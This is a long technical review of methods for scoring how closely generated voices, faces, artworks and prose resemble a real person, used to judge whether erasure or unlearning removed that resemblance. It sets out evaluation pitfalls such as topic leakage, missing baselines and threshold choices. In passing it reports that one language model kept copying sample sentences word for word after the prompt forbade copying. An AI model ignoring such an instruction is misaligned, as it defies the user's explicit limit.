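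Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, tested whether a speaker-recognition network's equal error rate predicts how well its similarity scores match listeners' ratings. They trained networks in 35 ways, combining five model designs with seven training objectives, and compared each network's scores with listeners' ratings for 16,905 pairs of different speakers. The rank correlation between scores and ratings ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 and was almost unrelated to the equal error rate (a correlation of 0.07). Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN had the same equal error rate, 1.47%, but the correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.41 for one and 0.11 for the other.

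Earlier studies did find that such scores correlate with human judgments. One likely reason is that they included pairs of recordings by the same person. Chen and colleagues show that scoring every same-speaker pair 1 and every other pair 0 gives a correlation of 0.715 with the ratings. This scoring can't show which different speakers sound alike, which a tester needs to know when an edited model produces a voice close to the person's but not the same.

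In the networks that agreed best with listeners, speakers' embeddings varied along few independent directions. When Chen and colleagues restricted one network to embeddings of three numbers, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Its equal error rate also rose, from 1.6% to 20.5%, within the range of 15.8% to 26.5% that they cite for human listeners on recordings from the same collection. At those rates, the original network would accept about 1,600 of 100,000 strangers as the singer, and listeners would accept 15,800 to 26,500. An accurate network can therefore reject a clip that many people would take for her.

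The problem is milder for faces. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people arrange pairs of artificial faces by how different they looked. They compared the results with six networks that had the same design but different training. On randomly chosen frontal faces, all six predicted human judgments about equally well. The researchers then created pairs on which the networks disagreed, which revealed clear differences between the networks. None fully explained the human judgments.

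No network was best on every test. One trained to identify people from real photographs did best on random photorealistic faces, but several others beat it on computer-modelled faces seen from different angles. A test on random faces can therefore make a network seem closer to human perception than it is on difficult cases. All the faces were of strangers, so the study does not show how well any network predicts whether fans would recognise an actor.

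A tester who makes a claim about what the public will see or hear needs human judges as well as recognition networks, preferably judges who know the person. The tester also needs the judges' false match rate, which is how often they mistake someone else for that person. To test for the singer's voice, the tester can mix the edited model's clips with genuine recordings of her and clips of other women of her age and accent, all matched for length and sound quality. If listeners take 30% of the model's clips for her and 28% of the other women's, the model imitates her little better than a stranger with a similar voice.

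## Scoring resemblance in artistic style

Testers can check a face-recognition network on pairs of photographs known to show the same person or different people. No such pairs exist for style, because knowing that one illustrator made two drawings does not establish that they look alike in style. One may be a quick ink sketch and the other a finished book cover, and a copyist's cover may look more like hers than her own sketch does. Her style is a pattern across many drawings, other people share parts of it, and no record defines its limits.

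Researchers mostly use authorship as a proxy for style. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, define style as the overall features of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork and composition. In practice they count two pictures as a match if the same artist made both, a definition they acknowledge choosing because it is workable. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, separates three questions that this definition treats as one: whether two works have the same author, whether they look alike to a person, and whether a generated picture reproduces an artist's manner. Authorship labels record only who made a work, so they can't establish whether a model still reproduces an artist's manner, which is what a removal test needs to measure.

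Comparing single pictures also misses a style that appears across a whole body of work. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 Van Gogh paintings by title and compared each result with the real painting. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.75, far from a duplicate. A test that looked only for copies would therefore have found very few, even though Van Gogh's style appeared consistently in the results.

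### CLIP and LPIPS

The easiest score to compute is the CLIP similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh". CLIP learned from captions, which mostly describe what a picture shows. When Somepalli and colleagues used it to find paintings in the same style as a generated picture, it tended to return paintings of the same subject, such as other dogs when the picture showed a dog. A CLIP score can therefore fall because an edited model no longer produces sunflowers, even if its pictures still have Van Gogh's brushstrokes. Other scoring schemes can also mix subject and style. For example, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses labels for Van Gogh that include "sunflower painting", "wheat field artwork" and "cypress trees".

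(Many erasure papers also print a CLIP score that has nothing to do with the artist. It measures how well the edited model follows ordinary prompts, so a high value there is good.)

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how much two pictures differ by comparing the features that a neural network computes at each position. Identical pictures score 0. A larger distance shows that a picture changed more, not that the artist's style is gone, though erasure papers often treat it as stronger removal. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports LPIPS alongside the answers of GPT-5, which named the style of each picture. The table shows some of the results for Van Gogh and the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, where NLCE is the paper's own method.

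| Method | LPIPS, Van Gogh | GPT-5 names Van Gogh | LPIPS, McKernan | GPT-5 names McKernan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 95% | – | 80% |
| SLD | 0.21 | 95% | 0.22 | 50% |
| UCE | 0.25 | 95% | 0.25 | 80% |
| ESD-u | 0.35 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| GLoCE | 0.43 | 96% | 0.41 | 97% |
| NLCE | 0.45 | 55% | 0.43 | 55% |

GLoCE has almost the best LPIPS scores for both artists, but GPT-5's answers indicate that it removed nothing. For McKernan, SLD changed the pictures least but also left the style least recognisable.

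Both columns have problems. The paper defines the distance as measured from the artist's real works, but it gives no value for the unedited model, which would be just as easy to compute, so the figures may be distances from the unedited model's pictures instead. GPT-5 named McKernan more often after two of the edits than before them. An edit meant to remove a style is unlikely to have strengthened it, so something other than style probably influenced the answers.

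### Classifiers and the unedited baseline

A style classifier works like a celebrity classifier, but its labels are artists. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used one in *ActErase* to test a method that replaces some of a model's activations during image generation. They used 50 prompts for each of three artists and counted how often the correct artist was the classifier's top prediction, in its top three, or in its top five.

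| Artist | Model | First guess | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Unedited | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| | ActErase | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Leonardo da Vinci | Unedited | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| | ActErase | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Pablo Picasso | Unedited | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | ActErase | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

For Van Gogh, the share of correct first guesses fell from 0.80 to 0.00. If each prompt produced one picture, that is a drop from 40 pictures to none, and the edit clearly had an effect. For Leonardo, the share was 0.00 after the edit and 0.00 before it. A developer who had done nothing at all would have reported the same result. The share of recognisable imitations that the edit eliminated is

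$$\frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before}},$$

which is 1 for Van Gogh and 0/0, or undefined, for Leonardo.

The unedited model may be bad at imitating Leonardo, or the classifier may rarely name him even for his real paintings. Running the classifier on those paintings would help to show which. The first-five column is more informative, since the count there fell from 13 pictures to 1. But a picture can count in that column when Leonardo is only the classifier's fifth guess, which is weak evidence that people would take it for his work. Picasso's results depend heavily on the choice of column. The unedited model could hardly paint like him if only the first guess counts, but it nearly always could if any of the first three counts.

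In the same tests, AdaVD reduced the share of correct first guesses for Van Gogh to 0.02, but it also made the model's pictures worse overall. On ordinary prompts, the edited model's Fréchet Inception Distance was 166.5, compared with 17.0 for the unedited model.

Some papers omit the baseline. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) tests the removal of Van Gogh's style from another image generator, FLUX.1 Schnell, and reports recognition rates between 0.00 and 0.08 for five methods but none for the unedited generator. With 50 prompts, the difference between 0.00 and 0.04 would be two pictures.

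Even with a good baseline, the classifier can't show whether an edited model behaves as if it had never trained on the artist. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared edited models with models trained without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. When prompted for a style they had never seen, the models trained without it still drew in a distinctive and consistent way, with red and blue watercolours for Monet and wavy brown and blue backgrounds for Picasso. Edited models that had passed the classifier test also avoided the artist's real style, but they drew in a neutral style instead of behaving like the models that never had the data.

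### Multimodal models as judges

A multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, can score style without a fixed list of artists because the tester can give it a reference picture and written instructions. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) prompts the model to score similarity from 0 to 10 based on features such as brushstrokes, texture and colour, and to ignore the subject and whether the picture is attractive. This addresses CLIP's main weakness if the model follows the instructions.

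Whether an erasure method appears to succeed can depend on the choice of judge. The table gives the share of pictures recognised as Van Gogh's in three tests of the same two methods. One of these is the test George and colleagues ran before they trained the models further.

| Test | Judge | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | Classifier | 98% | 8% | 31% |
| Sun and colleagues | Classifier, first guess | 80% | 36% | 2% |
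| *Neighbor-Aware* | GPT-5 | 95% | 75% or 100%, depending on the layers edited | 95% |

Depending on the judge, UCE removed nearly all of Van Gogh's style, about two thirds of it, or none. The judges don't account for all of this disagreement, because the prompts, the edit settings and in one case the version of Stable Diffusion also differed. Scoring the same pictures with all three judges would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

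### Embeddings trained for style

Somepalli and colleagues built a network specifically for style, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). They searched the captions of 12 million images for the names of artists, media and movements, and after removing duplicates kept 511,921 images with 3,840 such tags. Training moved the embeddings of images that share a tag closer together and those of other images further apart. The network also learned to give similar embeddings to an image and an altered copy of it. The researchers made these copies by flipping, rotating and resizing images, but avoided blurring them or changing their colours because that would alter the style.

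The test of CSD used 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists. For 64.6% of the test pictures, the picture CSD rated most similar was by the same artist, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and about 0.1% for random guessing. Most mistakes were between artists of the same movement. CSD confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted impressionist landscapes, and Picasso with his fellow cubist Georges Braque.

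One group of researchers scores a generated picture by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of the artist's works. After looking through pictures in the style of 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They did not validate these thresholds, and Frochte's study shows why the same score can mean different things for different artists.

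For each artist, Frochte calculates the discrimination gap

$$g = w - c,$$

where $w$ is the median similarity among the artist's own works and $c$ is the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. The Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan has a $w$ of 0.289. His works' similarity to Ivan Shishkin's is 0.319, so his gap is −0.030, and a typical Levitan is closer to a Shishkin than to another Levitan. The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists in a collection that Frochte had checked picture by picture. With only 10 to 27 works per artist, it was clearly below zero for just three of the 20, so the overall rate is more reliable than the verdict on any one painter. The rate also tends to rise as a collection includes more artists, since each newcomer may be a closer rival.

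The same problem appears in generated pictures. Frochte asked four image generators to imitate four artists with positive gaps and four with negative ones. The intended artist had the highest score for 88 of 95 pictures in the first group and for 1 of 92 in the second. Training a generator further on an artist's works did not solve the problem. At least 85% of the pictures for artists with negative gaps were still closer to the rival. A tester who checked only whether the right artist came first would conclude that these models could not imitate the second group, whatever the pictures looked like.

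Some of this can be corrected. Certain embeddings lie close to very many others, so Frochte subtracts each picture's average similarity to its nearest neighbours. Choosing reference works in the same technique, such as engraving, also helps. Neither step separates artists of one tradition who really do resemble each other, such as the illustrator and her copyists. The three other networks Frochte tried had the same difficulty.

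Frochte's figures also cast doubt on the 0.5 threshold. The works of the Russian illustrator Ivan Bilibin have a median similarity of only 0.250 to one another. A picture is more similar to the average of many works than to a single one, but with a median of 0.250, its similarity to the average would be only about √0.25, or 0.5. Many genuine Bilibins would therefore score near or below the threshold that is supposed to show his style is gone.

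### The artists missing from Stable Diffusion 2.1

Somepalli and colleagues used CSD to ask which artists Stable Diffusion 2.1 could imitate. They prompted it with "A painting in the style of" and each of the 96 names, and averaged the scores over repeated runs. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high. Ruan Jia and the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski scored low, although version 1.4 could imitate Rutkowski's style.

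After finishing the analysis, the researchers found a news report that Rutkowski's work had been left out of the training data for version 2.1. They then proposed that Ruan Jia, Wadim Kashin, Anton Fadeev, Justin Gerard and Amano had also been "either excluded from the training data or post-hoc unlearned/removed". The Rutkowski case supports the method, because the score singled him out before the researchers knew of the report. Their only evidence for the other five is low scores and a comparison with other models.

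A low score could result from the developer deleting an artist's pictures from the training data or editing the finished model. The developer may also have done neither. A general filter on the training data could have left too few of the artist's pictures to reach the imitation threshold, or the part of the model that interprets prompts could have changed, so that the name no longer produces a style the model can still draw. All the test prompts used names, so the scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A list of the training images could show that the pictures were deleted. If a prompt that described Rutkowski's paintings without naming him produced his style, the model would still be able to imitate him and only the link to his name would be missing.

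### ArtSavant and the uniqueness of a style

Moayeri and colleagues test whether an artist has a unique style without defining style directly. They argue that the artist must have one if someone can consistently pick out the artist's works from those of hundreds of others. If the same procedure assigns a model's pictures to that artist, they conclude that the model has copied the style. They built a tool based on this argument, ArtSavant, to help artists and courts, although US copyright law does not currently protect style as such. ArtSavant's reference collection has about 91,000 works by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on the website WikiArt.

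ArtSavant recognises artists in two ways:

- DeepMatch is a small classifier that works on CLIP embeddings. It assigns each picture in a set to one of the 372 artists, and the set as a whole counts as an artist's if at least half the pictures do.
- TagMatch describes pictures in words. It uses CLIP to choose from 260 terms covering 16 aspects of art, such as colour and medium, and then looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work and nobody else's. For example, 40% of the artists often use simple colours, but only 15% combine simple colours with an impressionist style. Adding more terms eventually leaves a single artist.

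On real works it had not trained on, DeepMatch identified the artist of 72.8% of individual pictures. By majority vote across each artist's pictures, it identified 89.3% of the artists. Most of the artists it missed closely resemble someone else in the collection, as Palma il Giovane resembles other painters of the Italian Renaissance. TagMatch ranked the right artist first in 61.6% of cases and in its top ten in 88.4%. It is less accurate, but a judge or an artist can inspect the tags behind each match. Those tags are partly a matter of opinion. When three people checked each of 1,000 tags, a majority rejected 17% of them, and all three agreed on only 51%.

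The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney to generate pictures from prompts that combined a painting's title with the artist's name. On average, DeepMatch assigned at least half the pictures to the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372 artists. The researchers describe these artists as at risk of having their style copied. For Canaletto, the eighteenth-century painter of Venice, DeepMatch recognised 88% of the real works and 70% of the generated ones. Sixteen artists had rates above 75%, among them Van Gogh, Monet and the living painter Jacek Yerka.

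The 20% figure depends on counting an artist as at risk only when DeepMatch recognises them in a majority of a model's pictures. An artist recognised in 20% of the pictures would not count, even though that rate is about 74 times the one in 372 expected from random guessing. The researchers add on the study's poster, *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that the figure may change as models and prompts improve.

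The titles in the prompts may, however, raise the number of matches. A title that mentions the Grand Canal produces a view of Venice whatever name follows it, and DeepMatch may associate Venice with Canaletto. Repeating the test with the titles but without the names would show how many matches come from the subject.

The choice of reference artists matters even more in a removal test. If the collection leaves out the illustrator's copyists, DeepMatch will probably attribute their drawings to her, and her style will look unique because there are no similar artists to compare her with. Including the copyists will lead DeepMatch to attribute some of the model's imitations of her to them, so the model will seem less able to imitate her than it is.

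### Van Gogh and artists with few pictures

Tests of style erasure rely heavily on a few famous painters. Van Gogh is the only artist whose style FlowErase-OPD removes. He is also the style target in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which checks whether the model can still paint like Picasso, Monet and Matisse. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* adds Warhol, Caravaggio, Picasso and Rembrandt. McKernan is one of the few contemporary artists to appear regularly. Pham and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in McKernan's style and used 960 prompts to check whether the model could still imitate 24 other artists.

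Van Gogh is a convenient target because a standard model imitates him reliably and any judge can recognize his style. He may also be harder to remove in some respects, since the training data contain so many pictures of his work. For the same reasons, results for him may not carry over to a living artist with a few hundred pictures online. The unedited model may imitate such an artist only weakly, so even a slight edit can bring the score to zero, as in Leonardo's case. The artist is probably not on any classifier's list, and a multimodal judge may not recognize the name.

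A name-based test can also miss the way people actually imitate such artists, which is to train the model further on their pictures. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied five historical and five contemporary artists. They first confirmed by eye that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not imitate the contemporary artists when prompted with their names, so a name-based erasure test would have counted all five as already removed. They then trained the model further on 18 pictures by each artist, and people judged over 70% of the resulting imitations successful.

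### What viewers see

Hönig and colleagues relied on human ratings because earlier work had found automatic scores such as CLIP similarity unreliable for judging imitations of style. They mainly tested whether tools such as Glaze, which add faint disturbances to pictures before an artist posts them, prevent imitation. Participants saw samples of the artist's work and two generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected pictures and one from a model trained on unprotected ones. They chose the picture that better fitted the artist's style and, in a separate question, the one of higher quality. Five people judged each pair. If they chose the picture from the model trained on protected pictures half the time, the protection had made no visible difference. With the most effective way of cleaning the protected pictures, the median rate was above 40% for every tool.

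In a pilot study, the responses were barely better than chance, so the researchers added a training session and warm-up questions that made people look closely. They also included pairs with an obvious answer, such as an imitation next to a photorealistic version of the same picture, and kept only participants who got at least 80% of these pairs right.

The same design would suit a removal test, with pictures from the edited model paired with pictures from a retrained reference. A rate near 50% would mean that viewers find the two equally close to the illustrator's style, though both could be far from it. Hönig and colleagues looked at pairs on which all five participants had preferred the model trained on unprotected pictures, and in many of them neither picture matched the artist well. Participants therefore also need to rate each picture on its own, as they did in the study's preliminary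 check.

The participants were not artists. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the weaknesses of protective tools. They argue that lay opinion still matters because an artist can lose sales when buyers accept an imitation. But lay viewers miss many similarities in style. When Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 people a painting and asked which of four others was by the same artist, the participants did worse than most of the networks, including CSD. A network may therefore detect a link to the illustrator that her readers would miss, and an artist might notice it too.

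Newer studies find only modest agreement between automatic scores and viewers. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), a Gemini model's agreement with human raters on style tasks was 0.519 by one measure and 0.581 by another. For *StyleJudge* (2026), Lokesh, Singh and colleagues collected 878 ratings of pictures that software had converted into one of 12 general styles, such as impressionist or mosaic. On the 728 pictures in ten of these styles, CLIP similarity correlated with the ratings at 0.168 and Gram-matrix loss, a measure of texture, at 0.041. Their own judge, a small multimodal model given two examples of the desired conversion before scoring a new one, reached 0.291.

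These figures may be low as much because of unreliable ratings as because of the scores themselves. The raters were three members of the project team without formal art training, and each picture had only one rater. In a pilot with 50 other pictures, two raters' ratings had a correlation of just 0.25, which could be due to chance.

Lokesh and colleagues used LPIPS to give higher scores to pictures that stayed closer to the original, and these scores had a correlation of −0.404 with the raters' scores. With the sign reversed, the correlation is 0.404, so the amount of change alone predicted the ratings better than their trained judge did. That makes sense when every change is supposed to lead towards the requested style and raters are looking for a strong effect. After an erasure, however, LPIPS would give the same distance to a picture that had lost the illustrator's pale washes and to one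 that had kept them but showed a different street.

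## Scoring resemblance in writing

Most methods for measuring writing style come from attempts to determine who wrote a disputed text. A removal test is slightly different because it measures whether a new text reads like the work of an author who certainly didn't write it. The methods are still useful if the tester knows what affects their scores.

### Counting words and characters

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, relies heavily on function words. These are the short words, such as "the", "of" and "but", that hold sentences together. Writers use them at different rates, mostly without noticing, and need them whatever the subject. Three invented passages of 20 words each show how a comparison works:

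- A: "The boat was old, but it was sound, and the men who had built it were proud of the work."
- B: "The judge was tired, but she was fair, and the clerk who had kept the list was sure of it."
- C: "Old boat. Sound, though. Its builders took pride in their work, as builders of boats in these parts always do."

| Passage | the | was | but | and | of | it | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
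| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The cosine similarity of the counts is 20/√(20 × 22), or 0.95, for A and B, and 1/√(20 × 5), or 0.10, for A and C. A is therefore much closer to B, the passage about the judge, in its function words, although it is closer in subject to C, which also contains "boat", "old", "sound" and "work".

Testers also count short sequences of characters, including spaces and punctuation. A and B both have a comma followed by "but" and another followed by "and", while C has neither. Character sequences capture punctuation and word endings that word counts miss, but they also pick up the subject matter, such as the sequence "boat" that A and C share.

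Real tests need longer texts and many more features. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, built a profile of such features for each of 400 ordinary writers. Between 69% and 82% of genuine texts of a few hundred words, depending on the kind of text, were closer to their writer's profile than to other writers' profiles.

### Learned embeddings and verification

A learned authorship embedding replaces the hand-picked counts with a neural network trained on texts with known authors to place texts by the same person close together. Authorship verification then works much like checking a speaker's identity. If two texts are close enough, the tester concludes that one person wrote both. Authorship attribution instead picks the most likely author from a list.

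*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six such networks on pairs of Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The best was a version of LUAR trained on Reddit posts. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) averaged 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. The two groups overlapped, so even the best threshold, 0.265, has a false match rate, as thresholds for voices do.

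Language models can also measure resemblance. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate small model on each of eight authors' books, including Jane Austen's and Charles Dickens's, and held back one book per author. A model that has learned Austen's habits should predict her held-back book better than it predicts Dickens's. A tester could check which author's model best predicts the output of an edited model.

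### When a verifier responds to the subject

Suppose a novelist always writes about fishing villages. A verifier trained on her books may recognise them by their nets and harbours, and so accept a fishing story written in anyone's style. Researchers call it topic leakage when subject matter affects a test meant to measure style.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express the difficulty as a formula. The probability that author $a$ produces text $t$ is

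$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\, dC_a(c),$$

where $C_a$ describes which content $c$ the author tends to write about, and $S_a$ describes how she puts a given content into words. A test of manner is about $S_a$, but the tester has only finished texts, in which the two are mixed.

The choice of training data can make leakage worse. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) points out that if the examples by different authors come from unrelated discussions, a network can tell the authors apart by topic without learning style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) found that learned embeddings respond to style, but they may also respond to topic. The usual check is to test a verifier on topics absent from its training. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) warns that topics with different labels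 often overlap, so a verifier can pass this check and still depend on topic.

An experiment by Wang, Tripto and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They gave language models a summary of a real text and had them write it out in full, either with five samples of the author's writing or with none. A verifier compared each result with the original text, and an attribution model named the five likeliest authors. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

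| Kind of text | Verifier accepts, no samples | Verifier accepts, five samples | Author in top five, no samples | Author in top five, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Email | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% |

When the model had a summary but no writing samples, the verifier still accepted 94% of its news articles and 86% of its emails. The summary gave each generated text the same content as the original, so only the increase with samples is evidence of imitation. That increase was about 10 percentage points for email and less than 4 for news.

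Testers can control for topic by pairing each scene from the edited model with one on the same subject by someone else, such as another novelist in the genre. If the verifier accepts 60 of 100 scenes from the edited model and 55 of 100 matched scenes (invented figures), the 60 acceptances are weak evidence that the model still imitates the novelist's manner. The Amazon collection reduces the effect of topic by including at most one review per product category from each reviewer, so a shared type of product can't explain why one person's reviews lie close together.

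### Imitation from a few samples

Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR to test six language models available in January 2026. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style and gave each model three reviews by one of them. They then asked the model to write a review of 600 to 900 words in a product category that the three samples did not cover. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

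Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The threshold was generous for these reviewers, whose own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. A text 0.26 from the samples, about twice that distance, still passed.

Even Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, and they still contained 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 identical sentences between two sets of genuine reviews by the same people. Any similarity score for writing therefore needs a search for copied sentences alongside it.

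Newer models may do better, but more samples per author may not help much. Wang, Tripto and colleagues tried two to ten and found little difference.

### Imitation after training on an author's books

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, works much better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had chatbots and writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. The readers were 28 people with creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw one AI passage and one human passage without knowing which was which, then chose the one closer to the author's style and, separately, the better written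 one.

The study gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. After fine-tuning, the ratio for style among the trained readers was 8.16, but they did not choose the AI passage eight times as often as the human one. They chose it 74% of the time. The odds of choosing it were 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, the odds of choosing the human passage were 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, and the odds ratio divides one by the other. The same arithmetic turns the other ratios into approximate percentages of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage:

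| Readers | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in creative writing | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
| General public | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned model's passages over the human ones more often for style. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Authors with more training text were not imitated noticeably better. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up, reports the same reversal among expert readers and calls the process "style extraction".

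The human passages were also imitations, so the study shows that readers found the model a better imitator than trained writers. It does not show whether they would take its prose for the author's own. ChatGPT had probably trained on many of these books before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on the author's books after removal would test whether it can recover her style, but a model retrained without those books might learn it just as fast.

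### Passages, facts and manner

A language model may still recite passages from a novelist's books, answer questions about facts such as her characters' names, or write new text in her manner. Each ability needs its own test, since a model may lose one and keep another. Fine-tuning can also bring back more than one of these abilities at once. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that it can make a model recite memorised books.

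The common unlearning benchmarks test recall of passages and facts. In MUSE-Books, which *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) uses, the model must forget four Harry Potter books but keep articles from a fan wiki. *EvoMU* (2026) describes the benchmark as measuring word-for-word repetition, answers to questions about the content, and signs that the text was in the training data. *DUSK* (2025) tests exact wording and facts that appear only in the removed documents.

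Another benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) explains that TOFU's forgetting score compares the edited model's outputs with those of a model retrained on the remaining data. A retrained model is the right kind of reference, but the invented authors have no books, so there is no writing style to imitate. Such questions are still in use. In one example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), the model must forget that an invented novelist won the Prix Goncourt.

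A test of style has to ask for new writing. The prompts should describe scenes that are not in any of the novelist's books, so that reciting a passage or knowing a plot does not help. Some should name her, and others should only describe how she writes. The tester then searches the output for copied sentences and compares the output with books of hers that were not used in the edit or to train the verifier. To give the scores a scale, the tester makes the same comparison for matched scenes by similar writers and for scenes from a retrained reference model.

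### Style scores after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, come closest to such a test. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, in English and modern Dutch translations. They then made it unlearn about 130 of them with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid specified text. Another language model compared each output with the original passage, scoring features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and point of view from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical).

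For the removed passages, unlearning reduced exact copying from nearly every output to none. The scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from about 1.0 to between 0.25 and 0.35. Before any fine-tuning, they had averaged 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning reduces stylistic similarity but that some remains detectable.

The experiment cannot clearly separate imitation of an author's style from recitation of the passages. Before unlearning, the model was reciting the passages, and a recited passage has the same style as the original, so the fall in the scores may show only that the recitation stopped. The resemblance that remained is also hard to interpret, because the original model received prompts about general themes, while the unlearned one received its training questions, which mention characters and events from the passages. For some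 authors, the model was supposed to forget only certain books and keep others in the same style. AI models had also translated all the passages, so part of the style comes from the translators. The study did not include a model fine-tuned without the removed passages and given the same prompts, though that comparison would have helped with most of these problems.

### Learning a manner from other people's texts

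Even after a developer deletes every copy of a novelist's books, the training data will contain other texts from which a model can learn her style. Reviews describe it ("short sentences, hardly an adjective") and quote examples. Parodies exaggerate her habits, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Pupils and admirers write books in a similar style. The model can learn much of the rest from other books in her genre, since a crime novelist's terse detectives and abrupt chapter endings also appear in the work of hundreds of other writers.

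In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on a collection of 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it forget one novel. They chose a novel published after the model's original training, so the model could not have learned it earlier. A standard measure of forgetting gave worse results for fan fiction sentences that were less similar to the novel. Jia and colleagues see this as a failure of the measure, because the fan fiction builds on the novel. But the model was also trained on the fan fiction, so even deleting the novel completely would not have removed what the model learned from the fan fiction. The measure also tests how familiar particular sentences are to the model, not whether it can write like the novelist.

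*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that making a language model unlearn one text does not remove all the influence of similar texts. Neither study scores resemblance to an author's style.

Nobody appears to have published the direct test of retraining a language model without an author's books and scoring whether it can still write in her style. It is therefore unknown how much of that style a model could learn from reviews, parodies and imitators.

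A small version of this experiment would be affordable. Researchers could choose a novelist whose books all appeared after a model was trained, then fine-tune three copies of the model. The first would train on books by her and 49 other novelists, along with reviews and pastiches of their work. The second would train on the same material without her books, and the third without her books or any reviews and pastiches of them. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds. If the second copy's new scenes passed for hers as often as the first copy's, the model did not need her books to imitate her. If the third copy's scenes passed much less often than the second's, the second copy learned her style from the reviews and pastiches.

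## Turning a score into evidence

Tests of faces, voices, drawings and prose all produce scores, but a similarity of 0.62 does not mean there is a 62% chance that two samples come from the same person. Forensic scientists, who have to explain such numbers to courts, have a method for working out how much a resemblance should change our belief about who speaks in a recording or appears in a photograph. A tester can use the same method after a removal, but it needs a large adjustment because the samples being tested were generated by a model.

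### How similar and how unusual

Suppose a speaker-recognition network gives a score of 0.62 when it compares a disputed recording with a genuine recording of a singer. The score supports the idea that she made both only if it occurs more often for two recordings by one person than for recordings by two people. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{p(E \mid \text{same source})}{p(E \mid \text{different source})},$$

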